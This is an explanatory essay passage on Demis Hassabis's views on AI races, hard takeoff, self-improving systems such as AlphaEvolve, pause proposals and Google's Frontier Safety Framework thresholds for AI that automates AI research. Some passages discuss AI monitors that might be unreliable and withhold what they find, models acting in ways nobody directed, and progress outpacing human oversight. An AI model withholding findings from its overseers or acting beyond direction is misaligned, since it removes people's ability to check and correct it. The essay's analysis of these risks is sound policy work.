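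People also bring up the Baruch Plan here, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which failed when the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage thought it was too early to say whether AI would go the same way. AI began in private companies rather than in an army, and its supply chain is unusually narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a $100 million machine that the most advanced chips require, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget. That advantage will shrink as China learns to make its own equipment. But Hassabis had in mind a project for the last few years before AGI, so the advantage might only need to last that long.

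Brundage suggested that companies such as Google might prefer a joint project to heavy regulation or nationalisation, and that some people in them would simply think joining was right. To overcome the fear of going first, he proposed that one company could commit 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, the first could go to 3%, and so on. Each could sign a contract that binds nobody until enough others have signed. This addresses the race between them, because no company would have to slow down on the strength of a promise. The companies would probably also need governments to exempt them from competition law, which has no exception for safety.

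He was vaguest about money. In some 10,000 words, he left open who could sell what, which is nearly the main question for a company whose products run on Gemini. The most helpful part of his plan is that it covers only the most capable systems, so companies could go on selling lesser models and products derived from the joint work. Google might accept those terms if its rivals did too, but it would still be giving up sole ownership of the most valuable product.

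A single project in the lead would also hold a great deal of power. Brundage wanted to separate control of the machines from their location. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves, and the most serious decisions would need the consent of more parties. He would give some of these decisions to people chosen at random, because a member with its own secret programme might vote for delay in order to catch up. He conceded that the project could become a vast bureaucracy, and said its founders should keep its tasks few and plan in advance how to wind it up.

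He was least sure about weapons. CERN is civilian, and he wanted the AI project to be civilian too, but he could imagine letting it do defensive military work and sharing the results widely. Google's history suggests that a civilian pledge needs strong protection. DeepMind's founders obtained a contractual ban on military use when they sold the company in 2014. By 2025, Perrigo reported, the ban was gone and Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. A treaty among many states would be harder to drop than a contract with a parent company.

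If the group built all this and still could not make the next model safe, it could stop for a while, but only for as long as its lead lasted. If the nearest outsider were eighteen months behind, the group would have less than eighteen months. Brundage accepted this limit and said that a joint project would still be better placed than competing companies.

Other designers have proposed smaller projects that would be easier to start. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels research institute, proposed a European version in *Building CERN for AI*. It would fund outside researchers in the manner of ARPA, the American agency that backs risky research, and run its own teams working on reliable AI, applications and hardware. An earlier CFG outline allowed like-minded countries outside the European Union to take part and companies that passed a strict screening to contribute money. Europe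 could start this project without waiting for Washington or Beijing. It might produce good safety research, but it would give the companies and countries in the race no reason to stop.

At the South by Southwest festival in London on 2 June 2025, Hassabis said that anything meaningful would need international cooperation, which was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", AFP reported. In the meantime, he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation". He returned to the CERN idea at Davos in January 2026, where the moderator of his panel with Dario Amodei called such an organisation "a million years from where we are", according to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. The testing body Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would start with the United States alone.

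## 2025: why a self-improving system could turn a small lead into a large one

On 3 June 2025, the day after Hassabis spoke at the London festival, WIRED published *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*, a video interview with the journalist Steven Levy. In it, Hassabis explained why it might matter enormously which developer reaches AGI first, and why it might hardly matter.

Levy put to Hassabis an argument from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. As Levy paraphrased it, whoever got AGI ten minutes before the next developer would keep widening the lead, so if China got there first, everyone else was "cooked". Levy assumed that Hassabis didn't believe this, but Hassabis said, "I think it's an unknown." He described a "hard takeoff", in which AGI systems write their own successors extremely quickly, so that a slight lead of "a few days, could suddenly become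 a chasm". But self-improvement might not speed up in that way, he said, and progress would then be more incremental. In that case, if several developers reached AGI at around the same time, it would not matter much who was first.

He himself guessed that AGI would arrive as an incremental shift. He gave it a 50% chance within five to ten years, and thought its effects on the physical world might take another decade or more, because factories and robots are still bound by physical laws. That is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but it doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, because AI systems could still improve very quickly inside a data centre.

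### Ten days apart

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that two laboratories follow exactly the same path, one ten days behind the other, and that a single number can measure their AI's capability.

In the steady case, capability doubles every 180 days, so the leader's capability stays about 4% above the follower's (2^(10/180) ≈ 1.04). Customers would probably not notice the difference.

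In the accelerating case, the first doubling also takes 180 days, but each one after that takes only 0.7 of the time the previous one took. The second takes 126 days, the third 88, and so on. These times add up to 180/(1 − 0.7), or 600 days, however many doublings there are. The number of doublings a laboratory has completed by day t is

ln(600/(600 − t)) / ln(1/0.7).

The follower is always ten days behind the leader, so its count comes from the same formula with t − 10 in place of t.

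| Day | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.94 | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 5.02 | 4.76 | 1.20 |
| 590 | 11.48 | 9.54 | 3.8 |
| 599 | 17.93 | 11.21 | about 106 |

For most of the period, the lead looks as harmless as it does in the steady case. Nearly all of the gap opens in the last ten days, as the doubling time falls from three days to a few hours. A ten-day head start is enough to open Hassabis's chasm, even if the leader has no secret method or extra money.

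The formula gives an infinite number of doublings on day 600, so any real process would have to depart from it before then. If growth levelled off around day 500, the lead would peak at about 20%. Even with a hundredfold lead, the leader would be only ten days ahead, so if it stopped improving on day 599, the follower would draw level on day 609. Schmidt's claim that nobody could ever catch up therefore holds only if growth continues or the leader uses its ten days to stop the others from competing.

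The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on. In both, a laboratory has doubled its capability once by day 180. By day 306 it has doubled it twice in the accelerating case and 1.7 times in the steady one, which would be a small difference to detect with the tests developers have. Less than ten months would then remain.

### What Google's safety researchers assumed

Two months before the interview, Google DeepMind published a technical plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Legg, based the plan on a definition of AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's. They also assumed it was plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030.

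They also thought it plausible that automated research would start a "runaway positive feedback loop", leaving people "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems.

Their case for this rests partly on a model that economists use to study research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort going into it, then

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds things up, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in step with A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore arrives sooner than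 the last if λ is larger than β, and later if it is smaller.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r, and the question is whether r is above 1. In the illustration, where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, λ is about 0.5 larger than β. The best data came from computer chess, where r was 0.83, below 1, though with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and several other fields the middle estimates were above 1, but the data were too thin to be sure. Shah and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not settle the question and that Google should still prepare for the fast case.

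Later estimates have leaned towards acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The accelerating case above reaches ten times its starting pace at about the same point, on day 540, so until then it is no more extreme than what some researchers now consider possible. However, it is a large assumption that nothing else would get in the way.

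Shah and colleagues also assumed that general capabilities would rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, and broad tests of language models had mostly shown steady gains. This assumption let them plan to test their safety methods on each new model and fix any faults before the next one.

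Shah and colleagues did not assume that progress would be smooth over calendar time. If AI supplies the research effort, that effort can surge, so progress that is smooth relative to effort can still be very sudden in calendar time. They singled out expert-level machine-learning research as the ability that could cause this, and Google's written rules also set thresholds for it. They proposed using AI to speed up safety work as well, but people would then be relying on AI systems to check other AI systems when they had the least time to verify those checks. They recognized this problem and wrote that any safety argument relying on AI monitors must hold even if the monitors are unreliable and withhold what they find.

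### AlphaEvolve

Google already had a modest example of AI improving the systems used to build AI. On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to improve computer programs. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a person gives AlphaEvolve a problem, a way of scoring answers and a first attempt at a solution. Gemini proposes hundreds or thousands of changes, an automatic evaluator scores them, and Gemini uses the best ones to suggest more.

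AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini itself. It found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. A loop that quickly improves one part of the work is soon limited by the time the other parts take. Still, Google DeepMind said that optimising this kind of code had gone from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and that saving applies to each new piece of code that engineers hand over.

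The loop was only partial, because AI did much of the searching but people chose the problem and the scoring beforehand and checked the results. When AlphaEvolve suggested a change to one of Google's AI chips, VentureBeat reported, the chip designers verified it before it went into an upcoming design. People also had work to do during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They built a test environment, tried a small run, worked out why the results fell short on data that AlphaEvolve had not seen, started a larger run, and dealt with new shortages of computing power. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between their simple starting design and the best possible performance.

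A week after the announcement, at Google's annual developer conference, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He called AlphaEvolve "an interesting first experiment" and said that progress could become faster still if someone discovered a self-improvement loop. In 2023 he had cited AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, to explain how models might one day rate their own answers. This time he cited it as proof that self-improvement is possible, at least in games, where the rules are simple and complete. He said the real world was "far messier" and that it remained to be seen whether the approach would work more generally.

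His answer ruled out an uncontrolled explosion but not a controlled one. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who was sitting beside him, was less guarded about the goal, saying "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". By 2026 Google was advertising the idea. Pushmeet Kohli wrote that the company planned to bring "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more real-world problems.

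### What could keep the lead small

The accelerating case depends on each doubling taking less time than the last, and several things could stop that.

One constraint is computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, assuming the AI needs as much computing power to run as it does today. But those researchers would also need chips for their experiments, which leaves fewer chips to run the researchers themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the dispute as a question of whether more thinking can replace experiments. If it can, millions of AI researchers can make rapid progress on the chips they have. If it can't, the number of chips limits progress, and adding researchers only lengthens the wait to run experiments.

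Chan and colleagues found the evidence mixed. The little data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Small trials use little computing power, but they may not show much about what works at full size. Hassabis had told Patel in 2024 that engineers' predictions often fail when they look several steps ahead. But a large automated workforce might find better ways to predict full-size results from small trials.

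Some steps are also slow however clever the researcher is. The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case the third doubling takes 88 days, so waiting for a training run could start to slow progress less than a year in. If no doubling can take less than 90 days, a ten-day lead settles at about 8%, which is twice its size in the steady case but still small. Developers could avoid this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same capability with less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

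The limit Hassabis mentioned most often was a lack of new ideas. At an Axios event on 4 December 2025, described in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence* (2025), a podcast episode released the same month, he said one thing models lack is people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives, since models stop learning once released.

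A system like AlphaEvolve needs a score to optimize. Timing a matrix multiplication is easy, but in 2016 nobody could have written a test that measured progress toward the Transformer. If automated researchers could only tune what people had already invented, they would use up the easy gains quickly and then slow down. This objection has weakened since 2025. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues had reported AI systems that were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

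Leads can also shrink for ordinary reasons. Brin told Kantrowitz that whenever one company made an advance, the others were quick to follow, in "a constant leapfrog". In December Hassabis put the Western lead over China at months rather than years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. But how much even a short lead matters depends on which case applies. A 90-day lead gives the leader an advantage of about 41% in the steady case and more than six thousandfold by day 599 in the accelerating case.

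### Caution and haste

Levy asked Hassabis whether the possibility of a hard takeoff made him feel that Google had better be first. Hassabis didn't say yes or no. He talked about the benefits of AI, the danger of criminals or rogue states misusing it, and the commercial, national and safety reasons to care "who's in the lead". He had already said that AI systems would carry some imprint of the values of the people who built them. Someone who believes this, and thinks a hard takeoff is possible, has a safety reason to hurry as well as a commercial one, because the first system might matter far more than later ones.

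A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to race is. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a one in ten chance of a hard takeoff, and is considering ten extra days of safety tests that would let an equal rival get ahead. In nine cases out of ten, the delay sets the company back about 4%, which almost anyone would accept. In the tenth, it could leave the company a hundred times behind, so the unlikely case dominates the decision. The possibility of a takeoff also matters long before one happens, because a laboratory that gives up ten days in its first month is still ten days behind on day 599.

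The same one in ten chance is also a very good reason to do the tests, since a hard takeoff would leave no time to catch an inherited fault later. Even a leader that wanted to use its lead to be careful could stop for ten days at most before the follower caught up, which would be very little time to examine a system many times more capable than anything its makers had seen.

The possibility of a hard takeoff is an argument for a general slowdown but, until there is one, also for each company to keep going, because a company that waited alone would still face rivals that keep racing. Shah and colleagues accepted this in their safety plan, noting that when an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much".

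Chan and colleagues warn that a government might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first or threaten to. A rival might do so even if no hard takeoff happened, as long as it believed one was about to.

Levy also asked whether Hassabis could imagine a point where the industry had to stop. Hassabis said the heads of the leading Western laboratories all knew each other and talked regularly, but might not have "the right definitions to agree when that point is". He believed people could overcome the technical risks given enough time and care. Levy replied that Hassabis's own timeline didn't leave much time, and Hassabis agreed.

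By the end of the year he was talking more about the race than about takeoffs. On Google DeepMind's podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry reminded him that he had once wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. He said that the success of chatbots had created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and countries, which made it hard to do rigorous science. He thought Google was getting the balance right. He also saw advantages in the race, which had brought in far more money and let the public use models only a couple of months behind the best. He admitted that he enjoyed the competition, which investors had told him was ten times as ferocious as the dotcom boom.

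He was worried about what more autonomous AI agents might do in two or three years, and surprised that governments were not discussing international cooperation more. He said five to ten years was "not long for institutions to be built", and the existing ones seemed fragmented and weak to him. When Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make people pay attention, he said he hoped not. If something did go wrong, he hoped it would be "medium-sized", a warning shot that might persuade countries to agree on basic standards. How useful such a warning would be depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. If it came on day 500 of the accelerating case, governments would have a hundred days to act on it.

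## January 2026: a pause if everyone joins

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Hassabis said that it would be better for AI to develop more slowly. He said so both on a panel called "The Day After AGI" with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and in a television interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. He told Chang that he would probably support a pause if all the other companies joined it.

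Hassabis had been thinking along these lines before he arrived. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described how shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open publishing were holding the field back. Hassabis said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast." A shortage slows companies down without any negotiation, even if they don't want to slow down.

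### The panel with Amodei

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, first asked Amodei about timing. A year earlier he had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He still thought this was not far off, according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum. He expected companies to build models that were good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and he guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish within six to twelve months. He said this loop might take a few years to close because making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it very hard to see it taking longer than that.

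Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He said it remained to be seen whether "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on" could close without a human in it, and that such a system would carry risks. Eight months earlier, he had denied trying to cause an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. He now took for granted that Google, like its rivals, was working on the loop.

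Hassabis's doubts were mostly about checking results. He could "definitely see that working" when asked about closing the loop in coding and mathematics, where an AI system can try thousands of ideas and quickly learn which ones worked, because a program passes its tests or fails them and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. Testing a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics requires an experiment, and he thought closing the loop in these messier fields might take AGI itself. He also counted robotics as part of AGI, and robots would put slow, physical hardware into the loop.

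That is a large exception, because much of AI research is code and mathematics. A researcher can change a program, train a small model and check its score far faster than a chemist can usually test an idea. If Hassabis is right about coding, AI systems could be improving their successors without human help well before they are any good at chemistry. Other parts of AI research are slower to test, as chemistry is. The largest training runs take months, and finding out whether a model is honest can require using it for a long time. A loop of this kind would therefore improve fastest at whatever is easiest to score, and more slowly at qualities like honesty.

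Google's published figures for September 2026 were somewhere between the two men's expectations. AI was doing much of the coding, but people still had to guide most of the changes. This fell short of the end-to-end work Amodei had described, though he had allowed up to a year for it.

Hassabis himself brought up slowing down when he was asked about a public backlash. He said that an international understanding on minimum safety standards for deployment was "vitally needed", and that it might be good to go slightly more slowly than even he was predicting, "so that we can get this right societally". He added that this would require some coordination.

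Amodei told Hassabis, "I prefer your timelines." He wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected, and asked why the industry couldn't slow down to that pace. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

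Hassabis and Amodei agreed that slower would be better, but they had very different slowdowns in mind. If Hassabis is right about timing, a slightly slower pace would add a little to the several years that governments already have. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. Progress would have to take about five times as long as he expected to match Hassabis's timeline.

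At the end, both men said to watch for AI systems building AI systems over the next year. Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope it took the two men longer to get there. The Forum's transcript, which was made with speech recognition software, attributes the reply to Hassabis: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credited it to Amodei. Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you guys could do something about that," and closed the session.

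Earlier in the same half-hour, Hassabis had described it as a sign of progress that Google was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly" into its products.

### "I think so"

New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, describes Chang's question and quotes the answer at length. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation could catch up and society could adjust, if every other large AI company in any country agreed to it.

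"I think so," he said. He talked about his old hope of a CERN-like project for the final steps to AGI, but said a pause by one company, one nation or even the West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. International cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment", he said, and that would have to change.

The claims in this short answer are not equally strong. Hassabis thinks slower would be better, which could be true even if nobody acts on it. He would speak up for a pause that the other companies had already accepted. He also thinks a partial pause would achieve nothing, which is a doubtful factual claim.

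The last few words of the condition require much less than a pause. A company can meet minimum standards and keep training bigger models as fast as it can afford to. If agreement on standards would be enough, the world might reach it sooner, but nobody would necessarily stop development.

### Who would have to join

Hassabis's condition was that "the whole world" join, but far fewer companies matter, so a pause depends mainly on China. According to an unsigned summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he put Chinese companies perhaps six months behind the frontier and thought ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the most capable of them.

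By his own figures, a Western pause would be of some use. If the Western companies are six months ahead and all stop for three, the Chinese companies would close half the gap, but the Western ones would have three months to study their systems and would still be in front. Amodei made the same point in an essay that September, writing that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because slowing by more would let Chinese projects pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

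The gap might also close more slowly than this. Hassabis told Chang that Chinese companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had alarmed Western investors a year earlier, had relied partly on the output of Western models. If he is right, Chinese companies would have less to follow during a Western pause, and would need new ideas of their own once they had caught up. He could be wrong, since a company that is always six months behind has had little chance to show what it would do in the lead. But if Chinese laboratories do mainly follow Western ones, a Western pause would probably be of some use.

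Amodei suggested a way to reduce the number of parties that would have to agree. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he told the panel, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". China would fall too far behind for its agreement to matter. The American government was instead allowing chip sales. Minton Beddoes understood its reasoning to be that the sales would tie China into American supply chains. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make a profit.

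His plan may make a wider agreement harder to get. A country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own and less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. By December 2026 Amodei was arguing for both approaches. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he opposed an American pause without China and thought the chances of China joining "very low", but added that "we should try". He considered a global slowdown more realistic, in which the democracies would hold China back with security and export controls, and China would limit its own AI because of the threat it posed to the Communist Party.

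### What would stop, and who would check

Chang described a pause on bigger models. Size is convenient to limit because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But self-improvement doesn't depend on size. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, made Gemini cheaper to train. During a pause on bigger models, a laboratory could use its AI systems to find better training methods and build far more capable models without making them larger. To prevent this, the pause would also have to cover AI research done by AI.

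Hassabis did not say who would check any of this. In 2023 he had refused to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, because only the people who signed would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them. Others have since worked on the question. In *Import AI 421*, Clark discussed a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI. The institute's leaders believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

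A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips and needs all of them for three months to train its next model. It promises to use them only for serving customers during a one-year pause, but secretly diverts a tenth of them. Training the model on those 10,000 chips would take at least thirty months, so the pause would end long before the training finished. But the same chips could run a hundred experiments at a time, on a hundred chips each, for the whole year. Inspectors could miss a tenth of the chips and still enforce a limit on the size of training runs. To stop automated research, they would have to know what every small group of chips was doing, and companies would be very reluctant to show them.

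### When to stop, and for how long

Chang asked about a pause without specifying what would trigger it. Hassabis spoke of collaborating as the world neared "this threshold moment of AGI arriving", but Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that people at Davos could not agree on when that would be. If a pause has to wait until everybody accepts that AGI is close, the person with the longest timeline decides when it starts. Hassabis's definition would delay it further, because he requires a system that can think of good scientific questions as well as answer them. By then, the loop in coding might have been closed for some time. It would be safer to base the trigger on how much AI research AI systems are doing.

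It is just as hard to say when a pause should end, because nobody can measure whether regulation has caught up or society has adjusted. AsiaOne reported that Amodei thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment. That purpose is more specific, but it is still unclear what they would need to find before the pause could end.

Hassabis also objected to the 2023 letter because he thought a pause could make matters worse. If AI development stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, he argued, a lone programmer might then be able to do what only a few large companies can do now. This problem is serious for a ten-year halt but much less so for a year or two. Even a short pause would end with everyone racing to train models on the machines they had bought in the meantime, unless it also covered chip production.

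He gave a fuller answer in July, when he published a plan. According to Semafor's summary, companies would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged.

### The replies

Wright reported that advocates of AI safety applauded Hassabis online. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. A critic told him that no AI company would give in to a few outsiders on hunger strike, but Trazzi thought the request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about the risks. After the Bloomberg interview, Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did.

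When Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause, he said he thought he would. He did not promise that Google DeepMind would stop, and perhaps he couldn't, since he ran one part of a company that answered to Pichai and its shareholders.

Wright supported the idea, but he called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to be ready any time soon. That criticism is fair. The statement would have been worth more if Hassabis had made it an offer, naming the companies, specifying what they would stop doing and proposing someone to check. The other chief executives could then have accepted or refused, whereas the statement he made did not require a reply.

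Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer, was more sympathetic. He thought the executives were caught in a prisoner's dilemma and crying out for someone to step in. That same week, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told Davos that the institutions countries use to solve problems together were under threat. But the companies are less helpless than Hashim's account suggests. Google spent $13.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the same issue of Transformer, so it had ways to press the American government for an agreement if it wanted one.

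### Minimum standards in New Delhi

Four weeks later governments and companies met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the meetings in Britain, Seoul and Paris. According to Lokmat Times' *AI most transformative tech of human history; Summit comes at critical moment* (2026), Hassabis said on 18 February that dealing with the risks would need international cooperation, starting with dialogue. He expected AGI in five to eight years. The next day, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said it might come within five. An agreement that depended on how near AGI was would have to allow for such changes in the estimates.

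In the keynote, Hassabis called for guardrails, monitoring systems and a debate that included artists and philosophers, but he did not mention a pause. He also said he was especially proud of a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance to bring Gemini to everyone in India.

He was more specific in a Bloomberg interview at the summit, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He said there had to be some international cooperation, "or maybe at least minimum standards around how these technologies should be ...". In January he had described minimum standards as the least that would make a pause worthwhile, but now he was asking for them without tying them to a pause.

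He described two dangers. Standards for deployment would help against one of them, criminals misusing a released model. They could come too late for the other, people losing control of more autonomous systems. A company can use an unreleased model for months to write its successor's training code, and rules that apply at release would not cover that work.

The two governments that mattered most, the United States and China, gave little support even to this smaller request. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." China sent few people to the summit, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The summit's declaration had 89 signatories.

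In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, Hassabis said that research on the threats from AI "needs to be done urgently". When the BBC asked whether he had the power to slow things down and give the experts more time, he replied that his company had an important role but was "only one player in the ecosystem". A month earlier, he had told Chang that his company had produced about 90% of the breakthroughs the modern AI industry relies on.

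## The written rules: Google's thresholds for AI that does AI research

Hassabis told the BBC that Google DeepMind is only one player, but the company does write the rules for its own models. Since May 2024 these have included the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out what the company will do when a model becomes capable enough to help cause severe harm. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. From the start they have also covered AI that does AI research, which Hassabis and Legg had barely mentioned in public a year earlier.

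Both men helped to lead the work on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, according to the acknowledgements in its first version, dated 17 May 2024. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and said it aimed to have the rules fully working by early 2025. It published revised versions on 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. In July 2026 it still listed the April version, 3.1, as the newest.

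### What counts as reaching a threshold

Google has two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reaches one if it speeds up AI development and the other if it can replace the people who do that work. Google has rewritten both thresholds, along with its plan for handling a model that nears one before the protections are ready.

| Version | Speeding up AI research | Automating AI research | If protections are not ready |
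|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Could significantly speed up a leading laboratory's research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole research process "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other safeguards |
| February 2025 | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Could automate the whole process "at a competitive cost", compared with people using AI tools | The response "may involve" a hold |
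| September 2025 and April 2026 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | No mention of a hold |

The numbers in the two earlier versions are closer than they look. If algorithmic progress runs three times as fast, methods that would have taken a year to find arrive in four months. But AI progress also comes from more chips and more data. If algorithms supply half of it, tripling their pace doubles the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2), the figure Google DeepMind (2025) used that February.

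The later versions give no number. The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and did not specify which years count as historical. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI progress ran at a steady pace until 2024, at 1.5 times that pace in 2025 and at 2.2 times that pace in 2026. The 2026 pace would be more than double the 2020–2024 pace but less than 50% faster than the 2025 pace, so a company could use the second comparison to call it the continuation of a trend.

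In 2024 a model reached the threshold if it could speed up research once a laboratory used it widely. Google has also changed this wording, so that a model now reaches the threshold only after people have used it this way and progress has accelerated. Google made the change because it expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into people's work, which are hard to judge by testing one model, and it can watch its own pace directly. It also doubts that any outside group would put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own experience should be a fair guide to what others could do with the model. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, but a threshold that a company can recognise only after a model has crossed it gives little warning.

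The automation threshold moved the other way, and a model would now reach it sooner. In 2024 the model had to take over the whole process and do it far more cheaply than people. Now it has to do the full job of "any team" at about the same total cost. "Any team" could mean whichever team a model can replace first or every team that Google might pick, and the second could require much more progress. Writing most of the code, as AI was doing at Google by September 2026, is not enough on either reading.

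Google's account of the danger also widened. In 2024 it treated AI research as a problem of misuse, in which malicious people obtain a model and use it to build other dangerous systems. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added that a model at these levels might act in ways nobody had directed, and that developers would probably build such models into their own work. By November 2025 Google's list of the main dangers included progress too fast for human oversight and government to keep up with. This is very close to what Hassabis says in public, so his warning did get into the rules as a description of the danger.

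### From an early warning to a decision

Google tests models for the relevant abilities with what it calls early warning evaluations, to find out whether a model is getting close to a threshold. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below the real one, so that it gets a warning before the model reaches the real threshold.

Under the 2024 framework, Google aimed to run these tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main run. Effective compute combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power in one measure. A sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

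Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no fixed interval between assessments. Google makes a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again if a later version is so much more capable that the old assessment may no longer hold. It also runs quicker checks on versions still in development. But the earlier fixed schedule was better suited to models that a laboratory uses internally for a long time before release.

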